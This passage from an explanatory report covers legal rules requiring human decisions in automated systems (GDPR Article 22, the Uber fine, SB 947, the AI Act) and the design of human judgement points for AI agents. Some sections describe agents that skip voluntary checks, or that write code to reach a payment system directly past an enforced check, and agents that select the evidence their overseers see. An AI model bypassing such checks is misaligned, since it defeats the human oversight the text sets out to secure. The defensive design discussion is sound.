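| "above $200" | Compute | The system holds the amounts, and the agency has decided not to add overpayments together |
| "28 days after" | Compute | The program can count from the date of the notice |
| "written notice" | Ask for a fact | Someone has to confirm what the agency sent and when; a new form, such as a text message, goes to the policy lawyer |
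| "overpayment" | Ask for a fact | The correct payment depends on the person's actual circumstances in each period |
| "serious hardship" | Refer for judgement | Officers with the same file can disagree |
| "may waive" | Refer for judgement | The policy gives the officer a choice |
| "unlawful order" | Compute the breaches of clause 2 and refer the rest | The program can count days but cannot recognise every ground of illegality |

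Terms referred to an officer need a human judgement point, and the design of that point determines whether the officer really decides. Terms that look precise also need care. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), which examines a traffic regulation, warns that some terms cause problems for programmers even though they are not open-textured.

"Overpayment" is probably the easiest term in the table to misplace, because it is a sum of money and so looks computable. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this mistake by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, although their entitlement depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe money for weeks in which they had earned nothing.

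## Where the law requires a human decision

The sorting procedure refers a term to a person when officers disagree about it or when the policy gives them a choice. The law may require a person on other grounds, even for a decision that a program would get right every time. The legal tests differ, so software that passes one can fail another. In German administrative law, the requirement depends on whether a decision involves discretion, and in EU data protection law, on whether a machine made it alone. Under a new California statute, it depends on how heavily an employer relied on the machine.

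### Decisions that involve discretion

German agencies began to automate mass procedures in the 1960s, but federal law has allowed them to issue decisions with no human involvement only since 2017. Under the general rule in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an agency may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits this and, in translation, "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment exists".

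Discretion here means choosing what to do once a rule's conditions are met. A margin of assessment is an agency's authority to decide whether a vague condition is met, with only limited court review. A legal provision must also permit the automation, so an agency cannot decide for itself that a task is simple enough to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, can name only a few uses so far, chiefly broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. Even the provision for the broadcasting fee, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the condition about discretion. Parliament amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes named in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) concern electronic communication and certificates for complete applications, not automation.

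In the illustration, "may waive" in clause 3 gives discretion, so section 35a would require an officer to decide waivers. Whether an officer must also decide what counts as "serious hardship" is less certain. German courts review the application of many vague terms in full, so the agency has no legal leeway in applying them, even when its officers disagree. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite "prevailing public interest" as one such term and doubt that an algorithm could apply it. A broader reading of section 35a would also rule out automated decisions on these terms, but they find no support for it in the legislative history. If clause 3 said that an officer *must* waive recovery in cases of serious hardship, the section might therefore let a program decide a question on which experienced officers disagree. The legal test alone would not identify such questions, so the agency still needs the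 sorting procedure.

Some decisions are formally discretionary but involve hardly any discretion in practice. An agency may have bound itself through internal guidelines, or the facts may leave only one lawful outcome. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat self-binding through guidelines as a borderline case and say that automation may be lawful where only one outcome remains. However, a program would first have to determine that this is so, which can require judgement.

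A German benefits agency would mostly work under the social code, which has a looser test. It permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code uses the same test, and tax offices have turned it into three routes to a human:

- a risk management program flags an anomaly, using criteria that the tax office keeps confidential;
- the office picks the return for a random check;
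- the taxpayer asks for an official in a special field of the return.

The random check is worth copying. In the illustration, the agency could use a random sample of unflagged files to estimate how many hardship cases its flag misses, including those of debtors who do not know they can ask for a review.

German law also requires an agency that automates its decisions to consider relevant information from the person concerned that the automatic procedure would not pick up. States have copied the rule into their own statutes, as in a bill from the Landtag Baden-Württemberg. If the agency's online form had only tick boxes, a debtor could not report that a flood had stopped her post. The form needs a free-text field, and somebody has to read what people write there, or at least a program has to read it and refer anything it cannot classify to a person.

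According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, a decision that lacks the permitting provision required by section 35a is unlawful but normally not void, and a court may disregard the error as one of form. If the program exercised discretion, the error is also one of substance and could make the decision void. An official cannot cure the breach by approving the result afterwards. The agency has to open new proceedings and issue a new decision, so its software should be able to restart a case.

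Bavaria's 2022 digital act drops both conditions of section 35a. It requires regular checks of the algorithms and obliges agencies that automate fully to offer advice and hearings from a person. Austria has been stricter. Its general procedure law requires a person to approve each official decision, whether or not it involves discretion. According to explanatory notes from the Austrian Parliament, fully automated decisions depart from that rule and need their own legislation.

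### Policies that allow no exceptions

Common-law courts protect discretion even where no statute addresses automation. A public body may adopt a policy on how to use its discretion, but it must not apply the policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider an exception. Lawyers call such a refusal fettering discretion.

The leading English case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), concerned a numerical threshold. The Board of Trade could give grants for equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company, holding that the ministry could have such a rule as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

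The agency in the illustration could lawfully use the income threshold it considered for waivers to settle most cases. But a program that rejected everyone above the threshold, with no way to argue for an exception, would probably fetter the officers' discretion. The agency therefore needs a way to receive arguments that its policy does not cover, and an officer who may depart from the threshold after reading them. The officer need not review files in which nobody has raised such an argument.

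An official must not hand the decision to somebody else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A court might well take the same view of an officer who relied solely on a hardship score to decide whether to waive recovery.

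### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does not mention discretion. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
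- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The article can therefore apply to a decision that involves only arithmetic. In the illustration, a decision that someone owes $500 and must repay it has legal effects, even though clause 1 leaves no room for discretion. To automate this step, an agency in the EU would need a law that authorises it, and its own six-clause policy would not be enough. The article does not cover a highly discretionary decision if a person really makes it.

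The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. Schufa argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank could point to its employee and did not know how Schufa had reached the score.

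One commentator, whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite, objects that the ruling replaces an objective criterion with an uncertain one. Anybody can check whether a person took part, but it is hard to prove how much a score influenced them. This is a real problem, partly for the people the rule protects, who rarely see a bank's internal records. But a signature was enough to satisfy the older criterion, so making influence easier to prove is better than restoring it. An organisation that uses scores can record the score, the official's decision and the reasons, so that a court can see how often officials depart from the score and why.

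If a contractor gave the agency in the illustration a hardship score for every debtor, and officers almost always followed it, the contractor's calculation might count as the decision under the *SCHUFA* judgment, even though an officer had closed each file. A high rate of agreement would not prove this on its own, because the score could simply be accurate, but it would be a reason to check whether officers consider anything else.

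### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, which may well be the largest penalty so far for a breach of Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took these to the French data protection regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU.

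The new decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and it deactivated accounts without any human involvement. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes two of the patterns that the software treated as possible fraud, which were taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare and accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation. Low ratings could do the same, and if they persisted, the deactivation could become permanent. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automatic decisions.

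Uber rejects the decision and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board reported that no court had yet given a final judgment and that the violations had stopped.

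The authority found that computers sometimes deactivated drivers permanently, whereas Uber maintains that it never automated such decisions. A log of who decided each deactivation, and when, should settle this factual dispute. On temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, Uber's reported defence is that they were usually short and that a human reviewed an account before any permanent deactivation. That defence is compatible with software having imposed the suspensions, so the question is whether losing a few days' income is a significant effect. The authority concluded that it was.

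The timing of the human review also matters. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) that such decisions should have been "looked at first by a human being". On that view, letting a driver complain afterwards does not make up for the missing human decision beforehand. The courts may yet disagree, but an encoder would be unwise to count on it. If the illustration's agency froze a person's benefit whenever its software suspected an overpayment, and an officer looked at the file the following week, a programmer could easily regard the freeze as a preparatory step. But the freeze is a decision to someone left without money for rent, so the human judgement point would have to come before it.

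The size of the fine depends little on the number of drivers. The GDPR caps fines for such breaches at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo puts that cap at roughly €1.78 billion for Uber, based on 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the fine at 46% of the cap. A large company therefore cannot limit its exposure by automating only a rare type of decision. Uber may also have to pay compensation, since PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action.

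### The United Kingdom's safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Articles 22A to 22D, which in most cases let an organisation make significant decisions by automated processing alone, as long as it provides safeguards.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who assesses this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B keeps stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health information. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, which have applied since 5 February 2026 (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a person step in. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what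 counts as meaningful involvement.

For an encoder, the main change is that the human judgement point may come after the decision and only on request. In the illustration, a UK agency could let a program decide that a debt exceeds the threshold and send the notice. The debtor would have the 28 days before recovery begins to ask for an officer, and the program would have to pause that period if she did. Hardship decisions would be harder to automate. They often depend on medical information, so Article 22B would probably apply.

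Huq notes that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. UK organisations therefore have an incentive to show that their staff were involved, because they then owe fewer specific duties. Under *SCHUFA*, by contrast, strong reliance on a score can bring the score itself under Article 22, but UK courts need not follow that judgment, which came after Brexit. For AI-assisted decisions by public bodies, Huq proposes filling part of the gap with officials' older duty to inform themselves properly before they decide.

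### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's SB 947 requires human review of some employment decisions even when a machine does not make them alone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies to employers from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog article based largely on law firms' summaries, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information.

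According to the summaries, the reviewer can use managers' evaluations, personnel records, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. An employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker then receives a written notice that names a contact and states that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The worker may also ask for a description of the data the system used.

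Of the laws compared here, this one describes the human act most precisely, and much of it could go into software:

```
employer may act on the output
    if a named reviewer has recorded supporting evidence
    and the evidence did not come from the same system
    and the reviewer has marked the output as corroborated

if the reviewer has not answered       do nothing
if the reviewer cannot corroborate     the employer may not use the output
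```

The second condition is an inference from the word "corroborate". If a warehouse system reports that a worker was idle for two hours, printing the same figure from another screen would not confirm it, but a supervisor might know that the scanner was broken. The code also distinguishes a missing answer from a negative one, as the agency in the illustration must do with unopened files.

A program cannot reliably tell whether an employer "primarily relies" on a score, so the safest design is to require corroboration whenever a score has contributed to a dismissal, even though some of these reviews will be unnecessary. Employers may feel little pressure to adopt this design, because the penalty is $500 per violation and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. If each of the 126 drivers in Uber's figure for 2021 counted as one violation, these penalties would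 total $63,000.

The law is also narrower than its predecessor, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025 because he regarded its notification requirements as unfocused. SB 7 would have required an employer to tell workers in advance which systems it used in decisions about them, whereas SB 947 requires notice only afterwards.

### Australia's unfinished rules

Australian courts have approached automation by asking what counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of his debt, including interest. The tax office later demanded more interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer lost a benefit he thought he had secured, so requiring human thought does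 not always protect the individual.

Parliament can avoid the problem by statute, and Australian social security law already treats a decision by an authorised computer program as the responsible official's own. General safeguards have only been proposed. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead a federal plan to regulate such decisions. A separate 2026 proposal, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support. An Australian agency that encodes its policy now should keep its judgement points easy to move, since the law may soon require them in different places.

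### Oversight of AI systems and weapons

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk AI systems, regardless of who makes the final decision. Providers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

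High-risk AI systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which covers the recovery of overpayments. But the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so a plain logic program for the six clauses would probably fall outside Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to its decisions. Adding a model that predicts hardship could bring the system under Article 14.

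The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. Many older guides give only the original date, so an agency needs to take the date from the current consolidated text.

Military rules leave even more to interpretation. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". US officials have explained in international talks that the word is flexible and that human judgement over the use of force differs from manual control of the weapon. A commander may therefore exercise judgement by deciding to deploy a system in a certain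 area, without approving each target.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member can veto a decision. Its drafts have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", together with limits on targets, duration and area. A program can enforce these kinds of limits once a commander has set them, but it cannot compute whether they leave her enough judgement, because that depends on what she knew about the area and how quickly the area might change.

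### From legal test to encoding

To satisfy all of these rules, the encoding needs more than a single field marked "human reviewed: yes". It has to record which rule requires each judgement point, who may decide, and whether the decision must come before the system acts. With this record, maintainers can find the points affected by a change in the law without reading all the code.

| Rule | Trigger | Required human act | What the encoding must do |
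|---|---|---|---|
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Discretion, a margin of assessment, or no law that permits automation | An official takes the decision | Automate only listed types of decision, each linked to the law that permits it |
| German social and tax codes | A reason for an official to handle the individual case | An official handles the case | Refer flagged cases and cases with relevant facts that the program cannot process; in tax, also random checks and requests |
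| Common-law rule against fettering | A policy that guides a discretion | An official considers arguments for an exception | Accept arguments outside the set categories and let an officer depart from the policy |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A person takes the decision, or an exception applies with its safeguards | Hold back even temporary measures until a person decides, and record how officials use scores |
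| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person intervenes if the individual asks | Send the required information, accept representations and reopen the case on request; check separately for sensitive data |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | A reviewer corroborates the output | Block the action until the reviewer has recorded supporting evidence, then issue the notice |
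| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | An overseer monitors the system and can override or stop it | Show the system's limits, and provide working controls to reverse an output and halt the system |
| US Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Require a named commander's authorisation, enforce its limits and stop when they no longer hold |

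## Designing a human judgement point that is more than a signature

An agency can partly meet the legal tests on paper by putting an officer's name at the end of every case. But if the officer has forty seconds and a one-line summary, the program has in effect made the decision. Whether she really decides depends on when the program stops for her judgement, what it shows her, how long she has, and what happens if she doesn't answer.

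### Allow, deny or refer

A program that can only allow or deny an action has no way to ask for help. A third result, "refer", lets it stop until a person has decided. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a checking program that sits between an AI agent and the tools the agent uses. It gives one of three results in a fixed order of priority (they call the middle one "review"):

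```
deny     if any matching rule gives "deny"
refer    if no rule matches the action,
         or a matching rule gives "refer",
         or required evidence is missing
allow    otherwise
```

Suppose the agency in the illustration has software that proposes when to start recovering each debt. On day 10 after notice, clause 2 makes the result "deny" even if the file also shows signs of hardship, so an officer cannot approve an early start by mistake. On day 30, either signs of hardship or a missing record of the notice leads to a referral. Ten other letters on the file would not make up for the missing record, because the program checks for a particular type of evidence. A person also decides when the software proposes something that no rule covers, such as phoning the debtor at work.

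In a test on 60,000 artificial cases, the program gave the right result 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tried 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, which two people had labelled independently with complete agreement. The rule-based programs were conservative on these cases, and a language model came closer to the human labels. Conservative decisions protect debtors, but every unnecessary referral takes an officer's time away from a case that needs it.

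### What the officer receives

For the illustration, a referral might look like this:

```
Decision needed    does recovery cause serious hardship, and if so, waive it?
Source             clause 3
Who may decide     an officer with current authority to waive
Proposed action    recover $640 from 3 July, at $40 a week
Why referred       the debtor's letter mentions a hospital stay
Evidence           income, dependants, health, the notice, all letters,
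                   with links to the originals
Answers            waive / do not waive / need more information
Reasons            the facts relied on, and why they lead to this answer
Time limit         10 working days, then a second officer, then a manager
If no answer       do not begin recovery; record "no decision"
```

The program checks the officer's authority on the day she decides, just as it checks a team leader's before accepting an order. Her approval covers only the proposed action on the record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its design for AI agents. After an approval, the system carries out only the exact act that the person saw, and the agent cannot suppress the referral. If the agency's software later proposes taking $80 a week, it needs a new decision.

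The agency must also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a referral. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) discusses a related failure, in which the checking program goes down. Where regulators require guarantees, the paper accepts only one default, which is that the agent stops. The same default suits an unanswered referral about debt recovery, because the agency can collect the debt later, but a family may not be able to undo an eviction.

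Stopping can sometimes cause harm. If the agency also referred some benefit payments for checking, blocking a payment because no one had answered the referral would leave the claimant without money, while making the payment might create another overpayment. The agency therefore has to choose the default for each judgement point according to which mistake it could correct most easily.

An officer's failure to respond must not count as a decision either. In the record above, it pauses recovery but does not waive the debt, because only an officer can waive it. When the time limit expires, the file passes to someone else, since otherwise a debtor could wait years without knowing whether she has to pay.

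### Where the check has to sit

A judgement point is useless if the action can happen without it. If the agency puts the hardship check in the officers' case screen, but a nightly job sends deductions straight to the payment system, every debt on the nightly list skips the check. If the payment system itself rejects any deduction without an "allow" or an officer's decision on record, the check applies whichever program sends the request.

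Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary checks, which an agent calls and can skip, from enforced checks, which every proposed action must pass. Prompting the agent to ask first makes a breach less likely but cannot prevent one. They concede that even an enforced check has a gap, because an agent that can write and run code might contact the payment system directly. The agency could narrow this gap by giving the payment system's password to the checking program instead of the agent.

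Some rules also depend on what happened earlier. Reading a customer database is routine, and so is emailing someone outside the organisation, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking data. Ordinary access control misses this because it considers only who is acting and what type of action they propose. Kaptein and colleagues' checks take four inputs:

```
risk of a breach = f(agent, steps so far, proposed action, shared record)
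```

In the illustration, suppose an officer must approve deductions that take more than $100 a month from one person. If an agent proposes four deductions of $30, each is below the limit, so the fourth will reach the officer only if the check adds up the earlier ones. If two agents are collecting two debts from the same woman, the check must also use the shared record of what other agents have done. The officer also needs to see the earlier deductions, because a request to approve $30 looks trivial without them.

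In this framework each rule returns a probability of a breach, and the program combines them:

```
combined risk = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)
```

If ten rules each return 5%, the combined risk is about 40%. A program that refers everything above 30% would refer this action, even though the risk under each rule is only 5%. The formula also assumes that the rules are independent, although several may depend on the same fact. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and they acknowledge that the data to calibrate such probabilities do not yet exist at the necessary scale. They recommend running new rules in a mode that only logs results before letting them stop anything. For the agency's policy, plain yes-or-no rules would probably be enough.

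### Whether reviewers catch errors

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain approval through a democratic public process before using it.

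Later experiments support part of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The agency should therefore make "waive" and "do not waive" take the same number of clicks. If only a waiver requires written reasons, busy officers will waive less often.

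Evidence of automation bias depends heavily on who reviews. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. Where experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Online workers often try to finish as many tasks as possible, which gives them little reason to check, and an expert with a long queue may behave similarly.

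*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) found that some reviewers resist wrong advice fairly well. The study compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed every feature they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

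Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. However, the difference remained after adjusting for practice scores.

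The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in four ninths of them). If the paper counted all of those rounds, the 45% includes people who were already right and had nothing to change. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

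Participants in this experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The agency could copy this by asking officers for a provisional view first, though the experiment did not test whether that order helps.

Withholding advice can also mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians whose AI tool could abstain. Abstaining reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. A referral without a recommendation is a kind of abstention, and an officer might take it to mean that the program found nothing wrong, so the record above states the reason for the referral. Explanations can also make decisions fairer, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found for AI-assisted parole decisions.

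None of these experiments involved benefits officers. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits, found no research that settles which form of oversight works there. It advises agencies to monitor whichever form they choose, and to give reviewers training, time and the power to overturn results.

### How much time each case gets

Suppose the agency in the illustration handles 40,000 cases a month and has four officers, each with 125 hours a month for reviews. These figures are invented.

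| | 5% referred | 15% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred each month | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Hours needed at 15 minutes per case | 500 | 1,500 |
| Officers needed | 4 | 12 |
| Minutes per case with four officers | 15 | 5 |

The situation in the second column could arise without anyone deciding to cut review time. A programmer might lower the threshold for signs of hardship to protect more debtors, and the officers would then have five minutes to read a file that needs fifteen. Each additional percentage point of referrals adds 400 cases and 100 hours of review.

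If the officers insist on 15 minutes per case, 4,000 cases a month go unanswered, and after three months 12,000 debts are on hold. The safe default protects these debtors for now, but managers will face pressure to change it. If 5% of cases are referred, randomly checking 1% of the other 38,000 would also take 95 hours, or most of a fifth officer's month.

Blycha and colleagues have the institution set the referral rate in advance. If an agent produces too many referrals, their system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing makes sense for the agency, whose software could propose fewer recoveries until the officers catch up. A second approver would double the work when the officers are already behind.

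### What officials must know about the system

Even with enough time, an officer cannot judge how far to rely on a recommendation without knowing how often such recommendations are wrong. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The difference in description had little effect on members of the public.

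English law may require officials to find this out. The duty to inquire comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), where Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the minister ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them.

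The duty is not very demanding in ordinary cases. Huq explains that courts let the authority choose its inquiries and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. But the wider the discretion, the more the relevant information matters. Huq argues that where officials rely substantially on AI, they must look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether the usual standard of review is strict enough for such decisions. Huq thinks it is, because an error rate can be so central that deciding without knowing it would be irrational.

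*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, applies the duty to a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the UK Home Office. In a pilot, the summaries did not refer back to the interview record, and 9% were inaccurate. The barristers argue that the Home Office had to measure the tool's errors, biases and effect on the quality of decisions, and compare it with alternatives, before adopting it. They see no problem if officials also read all the source material. They also want applicants to see the summaries, since applicants can most easily spot mistakes about their own lives.

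This is advocacy based on public information, and no court has ruled on the tool. It is unclear whether the 9% were inventions or ordinary errors. Even so, the figure shows why reliability matters to the person at the judgement point. If the agency in the illustration used summaries with the same error rate, 180 of its 2,000 referred files each month would contain an inaccurate summary. With 15 minutes, an officer might open the originals and notice the error, but with five she probably would not.

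### When an AI agent has chosen the evidence

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines military data fusion, which combines sensor feeds, intercepted messages and reports into a single picture of the battlefield. An agent built on a language model can decide which sensors to use, which data to trust, and what a commander's instruction means in the circumstances. Davidovic argues that an officer who later approves a strike is then judging only what the agent selected. She holds that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why the target was hit, but here the agent's choices explain most of it.

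She compares the officer to a prosecutor who signs a charge against an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file.

One reply is that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they designed and tested the system. Blycha and colleagues argue similarly about agents in general, using the example of an investor who sets her buying and selling prices beforehand and is fairly responsible for the trades that follow. This argument works for limits that a plain program can enforce, such as a permitted area or period. It explains why no strike took place outside the area, but not why the agent singled out one truck inside it. Davidovic objects that when an agent keeps redefining its own sub-goals, the result ends up too far from anyone's original intention.

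Another reply is that people can monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic doubts that they could keep up without other AI tools, and if they used such tools, they would be judging the monitoring tools and not the targets.

Davidovic too readily dismisses the reply that a person still makes the final decision. A prosecutor who can open the police file and question witnesses may find an alibi. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could check the aircraft for themselves, so their encouraging result applies to reviewers who can make similar checks. Davidovic's argument is convincing when there is too much data or events move too fast for such checks, but it is much weaker when an officer has the sources and an hour to read them.

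Commanders relied on evidence selected by others long before AI, but a human analyst exercises judgement and can answer for it. If a human decision is required for the sake of responsibility, Davidovic's objection holds even when the agent selects evidence better than analysts do. A more accurate agent might be the better choice if the aim is safety. Davidovic regards a ban as unrealistic and recommends better testing, controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

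Her argument applies to systems under development as much as to those in use. She found no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, a prominent battle-management product, ran on such an agent, although the Pentagon plans to use agents in this role, according to its January 2026 AI strategy.

The same thing can happen in an office. If an agent summarises a debtor's file and leaves out a letter from a hospital, the officer's decision on hardship may be wrong even if it is careful and well reasoned. The agency should regularly compare a sample of summaries with the full files.

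### Signs of a failing judgement point

An override rate near zero is the best-known warning that officers are approving recommendations without judging them, but it can also mean that the program is accurate. To tell the difference, the agency needs an independent estimate of the program's error rate. Suppose a careful review of old files shows that 5% of the program's recommendations are wrong. Officers should then change about 100 recommendations in 2,000 referred cases. If they change only 10, they are missing about 90 errors or more.

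Decision times also need to be compared with how long the judgement should take. Ten seconds may be enough to see that a debtor has died, but not to read her medical records. Press reports claimed that people reviewing targets from Lavender, an Israeli military system, had only seconds for each. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and attribute the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. A log of decision times would help settle such a dispute, although staff who know about the log can leave a file open while they do something else.

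| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The recommendations are nearly always right | Add test files with known errors, without affecting real debtors |
| Decisions within seconds | The cases are simple | Compare the times with the length and difficulty of the files |
| The same reasons in many cases | The cases are alike | Ask another officer to decide some of them from the originals |
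| Officers rarely open the originals | The summaries are accurate | Compare a sample of summaries with the full files |
| Many decisions just before the time limit | Officers are waiting for documents | Compare the number of referrals with the hours available |
| More and more cases without an answer | Staff are temporarily absent | Check whether the files reach a second officer |

If officers miss most of the test errors, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. The agency can hire more officers or improve the information they see. Until one of these works, it should have the program start fewer recoveries.

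## Building in a duty to refuse

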